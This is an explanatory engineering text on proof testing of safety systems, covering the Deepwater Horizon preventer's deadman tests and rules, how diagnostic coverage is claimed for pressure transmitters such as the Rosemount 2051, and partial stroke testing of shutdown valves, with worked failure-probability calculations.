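Cameron's factory procedure tested the four modules one at a time, and each module had to pass two tests. In one, the technician cut power and communications, waited 30 seconds to confirm that nothing happened, and then cut the hydraulic pressure. The sequence had to start within 15 seconds. In the other, the technician cut the pressure first and the power last.

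The order of cutting power and pressure matters because of the blue pod's fault. Its module A already registered a loss of power, so a loss of pressure alone would make it fire. If the technician cut the power first, the module would fire only once the pressure was cut too, as a sound module would. If the technician cut the pressure first, it would fire immediately, with the power still on. The CSB's main report says instead that the early start would follow the loss of power, but Engineering Services' account is the one that fits the wiring. In general, a tester can find an input stuck in the "lost" state only by changing that input last.

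The 2010 version of the procedure assumed that contact with the other pod was already lost, so it could not have shown that a module lacked the wire for that signal. The blue pod's module B had this fault.

Testing each coil separately would also have missed the yellow pod's reversed coil, since either coil could open the valve by itself. Cameron's procedure for refurbished valves covered this fault by energising each coil alone and then both together. Transocean's 2002 instructions also called for a test with both. Emails suggest that somebody rebuilt the valve on the rig, but investigators found no record that anyone tested it.

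| Test | Blue module A's missing wires | Yellow pod's reversed coil |
|---|---|---|
| All modules together, pressure cut last | Misses them while the battery has charge | Misses it if the blue pod closes the ram |
| Each module alone, pressure cut last | Misses them while the battery has charge | Misses it |
| Each module alone, power cut last | Reveals them | Misses it |
| Both coils of the valve together | Does not test them | Reveals it |

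The CSB states that neither fault could have passed the factory tests, but the pod in the blue position appears to have passed one in 2007, and Engineering Services could not explain why. Its appendix describes a blue-pod test from November 2007 in which the technician reduced the pressure last, which would have hidden the fault. In other factory tests, technicians altered the steps by hand, used external power supplies instead of the batteries, or connected test valves in place of the pod's own.

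The crew also could not have repeated the separate tests from their control panels, because the system could not operate each module's deadman function separately. They regularly closed the shear ram, but through a low-pressure circuit with a different valve. Like rodding at Texas City, this exercised part of the chain but bypassed the part that had failed.

### Watching a battery that does nothing

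The crew had no way to check the deadman's batteries from the rig once the preventer was on the seabed. A 2003 study for the U.S. offshore regulator had warned that a dead sensor, battery or circuit in such a system would first be noticed when the system failed in an emergency. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council note that the preventer acknowledged commands from the rig but had no sensors to confirm that a ram had moved or cut anything.

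A simple voltage display would have helped with the blue pod, whose 27-volt battery read 7.6 volts when the pod reached the surface in July, but not with the yellow pod, whose weak battery looked normal until it had to deliver a heavy current. To detect that kind of weakness, a monitor has to apply a realistic load periodically and record how far the voltage falls.

Transocean and other users had a reason to avoid such tests, because each one uses up some of the charge in a non-rechargeable battery. According to Engineering Services' figures, one full deadman sequence uses only about 1.5 per cent of the 27-volt battery's capacity, and drains a 9-volt battery about as much as a day and a half of standing armed. Replacing batteries on a fixed schedule is a cheaper safeguard, but it would not have reliably caught either failure, because the yellow pod's bad battery was about a year old and the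 blue pod's wiring could have run down a new one.

### What the rules required

In April 2010, U.S. rules did not require a rig like the Deepwater Horizon, which held its position with thrusters, to have a deadman system. Neither the rules nor the industry's recommended practice called for testing one. The rules referred to the third edition of the American Petroleum Institute's guidance on blowout preventers, under which crews were to operate all "operational components" weekly. The industry interpreted "component" to mean the ram, not each circuit that could close it.

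The government changed its rules after the accident, and the institute issued a fourth edition of its guidance, now called Standard 53. The CSB compared them in June 2014.

| | April 2010 | U.S. rules, June 2014 | Standard 53, fourth edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadman system | Not required | Required on rigs that hold position with thrusters | Required on all subsea preventers |
| Test before lowering to the seabed | Not required | Required | Required |
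| Test on the seabed | Not required | After first installation on the wellhead | At commissioning or within five years of the last test |
| Separate test of each module | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The 2014 rules did not specify a test method. Standard 53 called for an integrated test, in which electrical power and hydraulic supply are removed. The CSB warned that a preventer with the Deepwater Horizon's faults could pass under either the rules or the standard. The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, was then considering whether to adopt the standard's fourth edition and whether to prescribe a test procedure. It has since revised its well control rules, beginning in 2016, so the 2014 requirements are not a guide to what a rig must do today.

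## How a pressure transmitter's diagnostic coverage is claimed

A modern pressure transmitter continually checks its own electronics, and its manufacturer may claim that these checks catch more than 90 per cent of dangerous failures. An analyst works out that figure from the circuit diagrams rather than from observed failures. It holds for a particular plant only if the owner has set up the rest of the safety function to respond when the transmitter detects a fault.

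The Rosemount 2051, a typical pressure transmitter, sends its reading down a pair of wires as an electric current, from 4 milliamps at the bottom of its range to 20 at the top. A logic solver, the computer that can shut the plant down, reads the current. When a self-check finds a fault, the transmitter drives the current outside this range, either below 3.75 milliamps or above 21.75, whichever the owner has chosen. *Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis* (Chalupa, 2024) assesses the 2051. Rosemount commissioned the work from exida, a company that certifies safety equipment and sells failure data and software.

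### From parts list to percentage

A pressure transmitter's diagnostic coverage is claimed using failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). According to exida's *Combining Field Failure Data with New Instrument Design Margins* (2014), by van Beurden and Goble, the method first appeared in print in 1992 as "coverage analysis". The analyst lists every component and every way it can fail, and takes a rate for each failure from a handbook of component data. According to exida, its analysts then ask how each failure affects the product, whether the automatic diagnostics detect it and, if not, whether the manual proof test does.

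The table applies these questions to five failures in an imaginary transmitter, with invented rates.

| Failure | Rate (FIT) | Effect | Does a self-check catch it? | Does a test with real pressure catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A memory bit sticks | 40 | Wrong reading | Yes | Not needed |
| The output stage jams | 20 | Current stays constant | Yes | Not needed |
| The sensor's zero point shifts | 6 | Reads low | No | Yes |
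| The sensor responds slowly | 4 | Reads a sudden rise too late | No | No, if the technician waits for the reading to settle |
| The local display goes blank | 30 | None on the output | Not counted | Not counted |

The transmitter's dangerous failures total 70 FIT. Self-checks detect 60 FIT of these, so the diagnostic coverage is 86 per cent. The proof test detects 6 of the remaining 10 FIT, so the proof test coverage is 60 per cent.

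Real self-checks are similar. An ABB transmitter's manual, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Proof tests*, lists checks of the memory, the supply voltage and the output stage. In the output check, a converter reads back the current leaving the device to confirm that it is correct. These checks test only the electronics. To check the sensor, the technician has to apply a known pressure and compare the output with it.

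Chalupa counts a failure of the 2051 as dangerous if it moves the output away from the trip point by more than 2 per cent of the range and leaves the current within its normal range. The results below are for the version that measures differential and gauge pressure.

| Category | Rate (FIT) |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, detected by the transmitter's self-checks | 371 |
| Current too high, detected by the logic solver | 14 |
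| Current too low, detected by the logic solver | 85 |
| Dangerous, undetected | 35 |
| Safe, undetected | 52 |
| No effect on the safety function | 191 |
| Fault in a self-check, undetected | 14 |

The first three lines add up to 470 FIT of detected dangerous failures. Dividing this by the total dangerous failure rate of 505 FIT gives a diagnostic coverage of 93 per cent. The remaining 35 FIT are hidden dangerous failures, which give a PFDavg of about 0.00015 if yearly proof tests find all of them.

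The analysis depends on knowledge that few people outside the manufacturer have. Rosemount's engineers analysed the main circuit board, exida reviewed the analysis, and Rosemount then updated it. Engineers check such an analysis by deliberately creating faults in a real device and observing how it reacts. The fault-injection results that Chalupa lists date from November 2011, but the analysis of the current main board dates from 2020 to 2022.

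The last line of the table covers failures of the self-checks. These failures do no harm until a second fault occurs that the broken check should have caught. Ted Stewart (2016), in *Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis*, an assessment of the related Rosemount 3051S, says that analysts who do not model this sequence must count such failures as dangerous and undetected. For the 2051, that would raise the rate of dangerous undetected failures from 35 to 49 FIT. The true increase would be less than 1 FIT, even if one of these faults disabled every self-check, because the chance that one is present after 15 years is about 0.2 per cent.

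### The same transmitter with three different coverages

An out-of-range output current can count as a safe failure or a dangerous detected failure, depending on how the logic solver responds to it. Aschenbrenner (2004) worked out the options for an ABB transmitter with 476 FIT of out-of-range failures and 195 FIT of hidden dangerous failures.

| Out-of-range signals counted as dangerous | Dangerous detected (FIT) | Dangerous undetected (FIT) | Diagnostic coverage |
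|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 245 | 195 | 56% |
| Low only | 231 | 195 | 54% |
| Neither | 0 | 195 | 0% |

The hardware and its PFDavg of 0.00085 with yearly tests are the same in each row, and only the coverage percentage changes. Chalupa counts all 470 FIT of detected failures in the 2051 as dangerous. If half of them were counted as safe, the coverage would fall from 93 to 87 per cent, but the hidden failure rate would still be 35 FIT. A buyer comparing two transmitters should therefore compare their hidden failure rates.

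The instrument maker WIKA's *How to calculate the diagnostic coverage* recommends choosing pressure sensors with higher coverage, but notes that coverage applies to the whole circuit of sensor, controller and actuator. If the 2051 were paired with a valve that had the example device's 1,000 FIT of hidden failures and no self-checks, their combined coverage would be only 31 per cent.

### Why a 97 per cent test may find 69 per cent

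Functional Safety Insights (2017) describes the common error of entering both a transmitter's diagnostic coverage and the proof test coverage it would have without self-checks in the PFDavg calculation. One transmitter has 347 FIT of dangerous failures. Its self-checks detect 313 FIT, so the diagnostic coverage is 90 per cent and 34 FIT stay hidden. If there were no self-checks, calibrating the transmitter at three pressures would detect 338 of the 347 FIT, or 97 per cent.

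But the calibration can no longer find the 313 FIT that self-checks have already caught. It adds only 25 of the remaining 34, so its proof test coverage is 74 per cent. If c is the share of all dangerous failures that the test would find on its own, and the test finds everything that the self-checks find, then

PTC = (c − DC) / (1 − DC)

The proof test coverage is sensitive to rounding. Taking c, the claim for the whole device, as 97 per cent instead of 338/347 is a change of less than half a percentage point, but it lowers the proof test coverage from 73.5 to 69.4 per cent (23.6 FIT out of 34).

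A yearly proof test finds 25 FIT of the transmitter's 34 FIT and misses the other 9. If the transmitter is replaced after 15 years, its PFDavg is 0.0007. Wrongly applying 97 per cent coverage to the 34 FIT gives 0.0002, less than a third of the correct value.

Better self-checks can therefore lower a device's proof test coverage while making the device safer. exida compares two products that each have 100 FIT of dangerous failures. In the first, self-checks detect 10 FIT and the proof test finds 80 per cent of the rest, which leaves 18 FIT undetected. In the second, self-checks detect 90 FIT and the proof test finds only 20 per cent of the rest, but this leaves just 8 FIT undetected.

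Chalupa describes two proof tests for the 2051. In the simple test, the technician commands the transmitter to send its high and low fault currents, checks that they arrive, and inspects the device for damage. This finds 43 per cent of the hidden failures and leaves 19 FIT undetected. The comprehensive test adds a calibration at two pressures, which raises the coverage to 81 per cent and leaves 7 FIT undetected. If the owner tests yearly and replaces the transmitter after 15 years, its PFDavg is about 0.0013 with the simple test and 0.0006 with the comprehensive one. Chalupa warns that a calibration done with electrical instruments instead of pressure detects no sensor failures.

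### Coverage bands and redundancy

IEC 61508 grades diagnostic techniques by the highest coverage a designer may claim for them: 60 per cent (low), 90 per cent (medium) or 99 per cent (high). ISO 13849, a standard for machinery control systems, uses the same figures as boundaries between its coverage levels.

| Diagnostic coverage | ISO 13849 band | Dangerous failures that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
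| Below 60% | None | More than 40 in 100 |
| 60% to below 90% | Low | More than 10 and up to 40 in 100 |
| 90% to below 99% | Medium | More than 1 and up to 10 in 100 |
| 99% or more | High | 1 in 100 or fewer |

ISO 13849 also sorts designs into categories by their structure. Category 2 has a single channel with automatic tests and needs at least low coverage. Category 4 has redundant channels and needs high coverage, so that undetected faults do not accumulate and disable both channels.

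IEC 61508 links self-checks to redundancy through the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are safe or detected. For the 2051 it is (52 + 470) / (52 + 470 + 35), or 94 per cent. The table gives the highest SIL that IEC 61508 allows for complex devices, meaning those with microprocessors or similar parts.

| Safe failure fraction | One device | One spare | Two spares |
|---|---|---|---|
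| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Moving down one row in the table allows a design to reach the same SIL with one fewer device. The 2051's PFDavg of 0.00015 is within the SIL 3 band, but the table limits a single transmitter to SIL 2 so that designers don't rely too heavily on a calculated failure rate.

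It also gives manufacturers a strong incentive to reach 90 per cent. Stewart puts the 3051S above that threshold, but the rates he lists for its differential and gauge version are 82 FIT safe, 274 dangerous and detected, and 40 dangerous and undetected, which give 89.9 per cent. Rounding could explain the shortfall, but the difference between SIL 1 and SIL 2 should not depend on a rounded digit. Before 2010, IEC 61508 let analysts count failures with no effect as safe, which would have brought the same transmitter to 92.5 per cent.

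Extra electronics can raise a transmitter's safe failure fraction without making the device much safer. In Emerson's published figures for the older Rosemount 1151 transmitter, an analogue version has 120 FIT of hidden failures and a smart version has 115. The safe failure fraction rises from 66 to 80 per cent, mainly because the smart version has about 200 FIT more failures that are safe or detected.

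The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 added an alternative, Route 2H, which relies on evidence from equipment in service instead of the safe failure fraction. exida's criteria include 100 million operating hours for each component, at least a year in the field, and an audit of the data collection. Under Route 2H, a single 2051 or 3051S can serve in a SIL 2 function with rare demands.

The choice of route affects the SIL limit for the level-measuring version of the 3051S, which has 74 FIT of hidden failures instead of 40 and no additional detected failures. Its safe failure fraction is only about 83 per cent, so the table would limit it to SIL 1. Emerson's *Safety Manual* lists SIL 2 for a single device by Route 2H even when the fraction is below 90 per cent. Under Route 2H, adding detectable failures no longer helps a device qualify for a higher SIL, but the quality of the field data matters much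 more.

### Conditions for taking credit

The 93 per cent coverage assumes that the logic solver is programmed to recognise currents outside the normal range. Suppose that a 2051 protects a vessel from high pressure, the owner has set its fault signal to low, and the logic solver has no such program. A fault that the self-checks detect then looks like very low pressure, and the plant keeps running. The rate of hidden dangerous failures rises from 35 to 491 FIT, because it now includes the 371 FIT that the self-checks detect and the 85 FIT that send the current low. With yearly tests, PFDavg rises from 0.00015 to about 0.0022, a factor of 14.

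If the fault signal were set to high, most of these failures would shut the plant down. Only the 85 FIT of low-current failures would be added to the hidden ones, bringing the total to 120 FIT, but each fault caught would cause an unnecessary shutdown.

When the logic solver recognises the fault, it may only raise an alarm. Stewart assumes that it does not trip the plant automatically. The transmitter then gives no protection until a technician repairs it. If repairs take eight hours, the 470 FIT of detected failures add only 0.000004 to PFDavg. If nobody responds to the alarm for a month, they add 0.00034, more than twice as much as the hidden failures. The two contributions are about equal when the delay is two weeks.

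The checks must also be frequent compared with demands. Chalupa gives the 2051's worst-case detection time as less than an hour. Where demands come more than ten hours apart, he counts only the 35 FIT of hidden failures. At ten hours or less he gives no credit for self-checks and counts all 505. (For the version that measures absolute pressure he prints 433, apparently a misprint for 533, since its detected and hidden failures are 490 and 43.)

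The real change is gradual. With a check every hour, a fault goes undetected for half an hour on average. If demands arrive at random, once every ten hours on average, a demand will come before the next check for about 5 per cent of detectable faults. That adds about 23 FIT to the 35. IEC 61508 is stricter than Chalupa for a single device with frequent demands. Either the check and the response to it must finish before the process becomes dangerous, or checks must be at least 100 times as frequent as demands. At that ratio, the same calculation adds only about 2 FIT.

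### A fault found, and a chance to test

A technician repairing a detected fault could also proof test the device, since it is already out of service. Liu and Rausand (2015), in *Proof-testing strategies induced by dangerous detected failures of safety-instrumented systems*, compared three policies for a device with yearly proof tests and a hidden failure rate of 2,000 FIT. The crew could skip the extra test, do it and keep the yearly schedule, or do it and schedule the next test a year from that date. The table shows their simulated PFDavg due to hidden failures, with the average number of proof tests in ten years in brackets.

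| Detected failures | No extra test | Extra test, same schedule | Extra test, schedule restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 FIT (one in 5.7 years) | 0.0087 (10) | 0.0082 (11.8) | 0.0083 (10.9) |
| 200,000 FIT (1.75 a year) | 0.0087 (10) | 0.0053 (27.5) | 0.0062 (21.2) |

The benefit grows with the rate of detected failures because each one prompts another test. Liu and Rausand assume that every test is perfect, and they leave out its cost. They also derive a formula for the average time that a hidden failure lasts under the second policy:

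(1/λDD) × [1 − (1 − e^(−λDD·T)) / (λDD·T)]

When λDD·T is small, this is close to (T/2) × (1 − λDD·T/3). For the 2051, with 470 FIT of detected failures and yearly tests, the reduction is about 0.14 per cent. Such a transmitter has a detected fault only about once every 240 years, so the policy suits equipment that breaks down often. The comprehensive test is still sensible after a 2051 is repaired, because it can show whether the repair worked.

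### A blocked pipe and a healthy transmitter

An impulse line is a narrow pipe that carries pressure from the process to the transmitter. If wax, ice or sediment blocks it, the transmitter accurately measures the pressure trapped on its side of the blockage. The transmitter's memory, sensor and output all work correctly, so the self-checks detect no fault.

Chalupa's rates are for "clean service", in which lines do not clog. For any other service, the user has to estimate the rate of blockages and add it. If a line blocks once in 100 years, which is about 1,140 FIT, hidden failures rise from 35 to about 1,180 FIT, and the coverage of the transmitter and its line together is 29 per cent. That figure depends far more on the user's estimate of blockages than on the analysis of the electronics.

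Manufacturers offer separate diagnostics for this problem. Van Gorsel's *Certification from manufacturer perspective* lists one for plugged lines and another for faults in the loop's power supply. A plugged-line diagnostic typically monitors the small pressure fluctuations of a running process, which fade when the line blocks. Comparing two transmitters also detects a blockage if each has its own line. If they share one, a blockage gives both the same wrong pressure and the comparison shows no fault.

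### Predictions against field records

A practical reason to predict failure rates, according to Van Beurden and Goble, is that a product often becomes obsolete before its users have gathered enough data to measure its rate. They also distrust many existing records, because manufacturers may dismiss returned devices as "customer abuse" or "no problem found", and different definitions of a failure make one site's rates 2 to 20 times another's.

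Van Beurden and Goble compare total failure rates for pressure transmitters as evidence for FMEDA. The average of several exida predictions is 502 FIT, compared with 496 in records from the chemical company Dow and 420 in OREDA, a database of offshore equipment. The agreement is impressive, but comparing totals doesn't show how many failures are hidden, which could be 35 FIT or 350 for a transmitter with a total of 500. They also concede that FMEDA can produce "nonsense" if the analyst lacks good component data.

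SINTEF, the Norwegian institute that publishes the PDS handbooks of reliability data, takes its data from equipment in service. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) draws on more than 3 billion operating hours for equipment above the seabed at 54 facilities. Equipment experts and plant staff read and classified the maintenance records by hand. Ottermo and colleagues point out that IEC 61511 requires reliability data to come from similar devices in a similar environment.

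*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a presentation from The 61508 Association, includes a table comparing SINTEF's figures for a pressure transmitter with exida's predictions. The PFDavg values in the table assume yearly proof tests that detect every failure.

| Transmitter | Basis | Dangerous detected (FIT) | Hidden (FIT) | Coverage | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosemount 2051 | FMEDA | 470 | 35 | 93% | 0.00015 |
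| Rosemount 3051S | FMEDA | 274 | 40 | 87% | 0.00018 |
| 3051S, level version | FMEDA | 274 | 74 | 79% | 0.00032 |
| Generic, SINTEF | Mainly field data | 800 | 500 | 62% | 0.0022 |

SINTEF's hidden failure rate is 14 times the 2051's. The presentation also calculates a PFDavg of 0.00024 for three transmitters with SINTEF's failure rate, any two of which can trip the plant, assuming that 10 per cent of failures have a common cause. By these figures, the three together perform worse than a single 2051 with Chalupa's failure rate.

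Van Beurden and Goble reject the comparison because SINTEF's figure includes the isolation valves and process connections as well as the transmitter. Their objection is fair when judging the transmitter alone. But the safety function also needs an open path to the process, so a designer who uses the 35 FIT and adds nothing for the connections omits a real source of failure. Nobody has determined how much of the gap comes from the connections and how much from optimistic prediction.

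The two methods are not fully independent. exida's component handbook is also based on field data, which Chalupa puts at over 400 billion operating hours. SINTEF's coverage estimates rest partly on expert judgement and manufacturers' certificates, and Ottermo and colleagues give exida's website as an example of where to find these certificates. Maintenance records alone are a poor guide to coverage, because a hidden failure is recorded only if a test or a demand reveals it.

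SINTEF has also changed its definition of coverage. Hauge (2010), in *Reliability Data for Safety Instrumented Systems*, counted a failure as detected if staff noticed it between tests. The 2021 edition counts only failures found by automatic diagnostics. A coverage of 62 per cent under the older definition would mean that self-checks alone catch less than that.

An owner can check the figures against the plant's own records. A hundred transmitters accumulate 8.76 million operating hours in ten years. Over that period, their proof tests should reveal about 0.3 hidden failures at 35 FIT and about 4.4 at 500 FIT. If the true rate were 500 FIT and the tests found 80 per cent of hidden failures, the chance of finding none in ten years would be about 3 per cent. Finding four or five would be almost impossible if the true rate were 35 FIT. Chalupa tells users to adopt the higher rate if good site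 data support one. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) gives methods for updating failure rates and test intervals from such records. *APOS 2.0* (Lundteigen and Håbrekke, 2026) describes a project to share operating failure data between companies for the next PDS handbook.

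## Shutdown valves and the partial stroke test

An emergency shutdown valve may stand open for years while oil, gas or chemicals flow through it, and then have to close within seconds. It is often the weakest part of a safety function. Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, a doctoral thesis at Swansea University, found that reliability databases put the valve's dangerous failure rate between about 200 and 2,500 FIT. His own component-by-component analysis gave 1,021 FIT. Most of these failures stay hidden because shutdown valves have few or no self-checks. If such a valve were paired with the Rosemount 2051 transmitter, which has 35 FIT of hidden failures, the valve would account for about 97 per cent of their combined total.

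The obvious way to test a shutdown valve is to close it, but that usually stops production. A partial stroke test closes the valve slightly and reopens it while the plant keeps running. This shows that the valve is not stuck, but does not show that it will close fully or seal.

### How a shutdown valve fails

The valve assembly consists mainly of a small, electrically operated solenoid valve, an actuator and the main valve. The solenoid valve lets compressed air into the actuator, where it pushes a piston against a spring and holds the main valve open. The main valve is often a ball with a hole through it. To shut it, the logic solver cuts power to the solenoid, the air escapes, and the spring turns the ball 90 degrees. A loss of power or air also closes the valve, but this fail-safe design does not help if a part jams.

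Dirt and corrosion are the most frequent causes of sticking, according to *Partial Stroke Tests*, which Nigri, Delle Site and colleagues wrote for the Italian workplace insurance institute INAIL. Customers returned 479 failed valve assemblies to one manufacturer in 2017. Of these, 176 had stuck, 287 had leaked and 16 had moved too slowly. Some of the leaks may have been to the outside, which is hazardous in itself but does not stop a valve from closing.

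The table compares a partial test with a full closure that includes timing but no leak test.

| Failure | Partial stroke test | Full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Solenoid sticks and does not release the air | Reveals it if the test uses that solenoid | Reveals it |
| Air line is blocked, or the actuator has seized | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Ball has stuck open | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Valve closes too slowly | May reveal it | Reveals it |
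| Valve starts to close, then jams | Misses it | Reveals it |
| Stem turns but the ball does not | Misses it | Misses it, unless flow or pressure confirms closure |
| Seat leaks when the valve is closed | Misses it | Misses it |

A leaking seat is not always a dangerous failure. According to Kriescher, throttling the flow is typically enough for a safety function, but company standards often require tight shut-off even so. Proving tight shut-off takes a leak test, which ordinary pipework is rarely equipped for. The valve can be tested in a workshop instead, but somebody may make a mistake when reinstalling it.

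### Moving the valve part of the way

Kriescher cites a downtime cost of about £17,000 an hour for a process plant, and assumes that a test takes four hours. Testing one valve every quarter would then cost £272,000 a year, and testing it twice a year would cost £136,000 (he prints £34,000, apparently by mistake). A full closure can also put strong stresses on the valve, as *Reliability modeling subsea SIS partial testing subject to delayed restoration* points out.

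A partial stroke test typically moves the valve through 5 to 20 per cent of its travel. The test equipment releases some air from the actuator, checks that the valve reaches a preset position, and restores the air to reopen it. A sensor records the valve's position and a timer shows how quickly it moved. Some systems also record the air pressure in the actuator. If the pressure has to fall further than in earlier tests before the valve starts to move, friction is increasing, and the crew can act before the valve sticks.

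The simplest method is a switch that cuts power to the solenoid for as long as an operator holds it. This tests the solenoid as well as the valve, but an operator who holds the switch too long may shut down the plant. A positioner, which controls the air to the actuator, can instead move the valve to a set point automatically. Some positioners do this without operating the shutdown solenoid, which then needs its own test. A third option is a mechanical stop, which keeps the valve from moving too far but also prevents it from closing if an emergency occurs during the test.

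### The formula with two kinds of test

The earlier formula for tests that miss failures also works here, with the full test in place of the overhaul. Let θ be the share of hidden failures that the partial test finds, Tp the interval between partial tests, and Tf the interval between full tests. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give

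PFDavg ≈ θ·λDU·Tp/2 + (1 − θ)·λDU·Tf/2

Suppose a valve has the example device's failure rate of 1,000 FIT, which is close to Kriescher's figure. It gets a partial test every quarter (2,190 hours), which finds 60 per cent of hidden failures, and a full test every four years (35,040 hours), which finds the rest.

Failures that the partial test finds: 0.6 × 0.000001 × 2,190 / 2 = 0.0007

Failures that only the full test finds: 0.4 × 0.000001 × 35,040 / 2 = 0.0070

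The total is 0.0077, compared with 0.0175 without partial tests, so the valve moves from SIL 1 to SIL 2. Over 90 per cent of the 0.0077 comes from failures that the partial test cannot detect, so monthly partial tests would only reduce the total to 0.0072.

The calculation overstates how many failures the full test finds. Valve Magazine's *Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective?* puts the coverage of a full closure without a leak test at about 70 per cent, and Kriescher's component analyses give 71 to 87 per cent. If coverage is 80 per cent and the owner overhauls the valve after 16 years, 60 per cent of failures stay hidden for an average of six or seven weeks, 20 per cent for two years and 20 per cent for eight years. PFDavg is then 0.018, which is SIL 1 again, and more than three-quarters of it comes from failures that neither test finds. For a valve that has to seal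 tightly, a leak test at each shutdown would help far more than extra partial tests.

### Why coverage estimates differ

Published estimates of partial test coverage range from about 20 to 80 per cent. In a worked example, Rausand and Lundteigen take the share of each type of failure from a database of offshore equipment, adjust it using expert judgement, and then judge how likely the partial test is to reveal that type of failure.

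| Failure | Share of hidden failures | Chance that the partial test reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% |
| Starts, but does not close fully | 8% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% |
| Moves too slowly | 24% | 70% |
| Leaks when closed | 20% | 0% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a coverage of 65 per cent. Rausand and Lundteigen then multiply this by a score for how far the plant can trust its test results. The score comes from a checklist of questions, such as whether the plant has defined what counts as a pass and whether it measures how far the stem moves. In their example the score is 0.89, which lowers the coverage to 58 per cent. A "no" counts half as much as a "yes", so even a plant that answered "no" to everything would score 0.5.

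If the safety function could tolerate a leak, the failures in the last row would no longer count as dangerous, and coverage would rise from 58 to 72 per cent with the same valve and test. Published figures vary partly because they are based on different decisions about what the valve has to do.

Coverage also depends partly on the test equipment. *Functional Testing of Valves* (2007), a master's thesis on the Kollsnes gas plant in Norway, analysed three test systems, two for each valve. For one air-operated ball valve, estimated coverage was 21 per cent with one system, which did not test the solenoid, and 56 per cent with the other. For hydraulic gate valves, the estimates were 66 and 74 per cent.

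Coverage also depends on the fluid. *Partial Stroke Test Coverage Assignment Recommendations*, from the consultancy Kenexis, suggests 70 per cent for typical service, 60 per cent for fluids that corrode the valve or leave deposits, and 80 per cent for very clean fluids such as purchased natural gas. These are rules of thumb for a first calculation. A component analysis is more specific but also depends on judgement. In the data sets that Kriescher compared, the failure rate for one part of the solenoid valve ranged from 1 to 220 FIT.

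Nigri and colleagues calculated a coverage of 60 per cent by dividing the failure rate found in partial tests by an assumed total. To get that total, they treated half of all failures as dangerous and accepted the manufacturer's claim that self-checks detect 60 per cent of those. Their data came from tests of 9,995 valves in 2018, in which partial tests found 62 failures, full closures found another 10, and closures under operating conditions found 21 more. Partial tests therefore found 67 per cent of the 93 failures found, but the number missed by all three is unknown.

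### When to schedule partial tests

Spacing partial tests evenly is not always best. In *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010) studied six oxygen sensors, any two of which could perform the safety function. The sensors had a full test every year and three partial tests in between. The partial tests had an estimated coverage of 42 per cent.

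| Partial tests | PFDavg |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0103 |
| After 3, 6 and 9 months | 0.00206 |
| After 4.8, 7.8 and 10.1 months | 0.00187 |

Moving the same three tests later in the year reduced PFDavg by about 10 per cent and the peak PFD by more than 25 per cent. Later tests achieve more because the system fails only when five of the six sensors have failed, which is very unlikely soon after a full test but much more likely towards the end of the year.

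This reasoning does not carry over to a single valve. If the intervals between its tests are T₁, T₂ and so on, the failures that partial tests can find contribute

θ·λDU·(T₁² + T₂² + …) / (2·Tf)

For a fixed total time, the sum of squares is smallest when all the intervals are equal, so evenly spaced tests are best for a single valve with a constant failure rate. For two valves in series, either of which can stop the flow, the best test times are slightly later according to the formula of Brissaud and colleagues. With 60 per cent coverage and one partial test between full tests, the best time is 54 per cent of the way through the interval, but testing then instead of at the midpoint lowers PFDavg by less than 1 per cent. A plant can schedule partial tests for convenience, provided that the gaps stay roughly equal.

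### Wear and unwanted shutdowns

Testing could improve a valve's reliability or reduce it. Nigri and colleagues argue that moving the valve dislodges dirt before it causes sticking. Rausand and Lundteigen also list less sticking as a benefit, but they say testing adds wear on parts such as solenoids and may introduce new causes of failure. Neither source gives field data comparing tested valves with untested ones.

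Mathematical models do not settle the question. Dan and Liu (2024), in *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes*, argue that a constant failure rate is unrealistic for subsea valves, which degrade with age. Their own model assumes tests do no harm. They describe an earlier model in which the failure rate rises as tests degrade the valve, but an expert has to choose the size of the increase.

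In the four-year example, partial tests cut PFDavg from 0.0175 to 0.0077, so wear from testing would have to multiply the valve's failure rate by about 2.3 to cancel the benefit. Damage on that scale should be noticeable in maintenance records, so moderate wear is a reason to watch those records rather than to give up partial testing.

Unwanted shutdowns are a more immediate concern for operators. In a test that cuts power to a single solenoid, the valve closes completely if the solenoid fails to reset. Kriescher notes that a second solenoid can prevent this, and that a large gas terminal may have up to 100 shutdown valves. If a terminal tested 100 valves every quarter, and one test in 1,000 caused an unwanted shutdown, it would have one about every two and a half years. The one-in-1,000 rate is only an illustration, since none of these sources gives a measured rate.

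Nigri and colleagues warn that valves are unavailable even during partial tests. If a mechanical stop blocks the example valve for an hour each quarter, it adds nearly 0.0005 to PFDavg. If the crew forgets to remove the stop after one test in 1,000, and it stays until the next test, that adds another 0.001, which is more than the 0.0007 from all the failures that the partial test can find. The same kind of mistake was made at Buncefield.

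### Using partial tests to postpone full ones

Rausand and Lundteigen describe two reasons for introducing partial tests. A plant can keep its full tests at the same interval and lower its PFDavg, or it can do full tests less often and keep PFDavg the same. If full tests alone took place at interval T, the new interval that leaves PFDavg unchanged is

Tf = (T − θ·Tp) / (1 − θ)

The failure rate cancels out, so the result depends on the coverage. The example valve has a PFDavg of 0.0044 with yearly full tests. The table shows the effect of adding quarterly partial tests, and the last column assumes a true coverage of only 40 per cent.

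| Coverage assumed | New interval between full tests | PFDavg if coverage is really 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 years | 0.0044 |
| 60% | 2.1 years | 0.0060 |
| 70% | 2.75 years | 0.0077 |
| 80% | 4 years | 0.011 |

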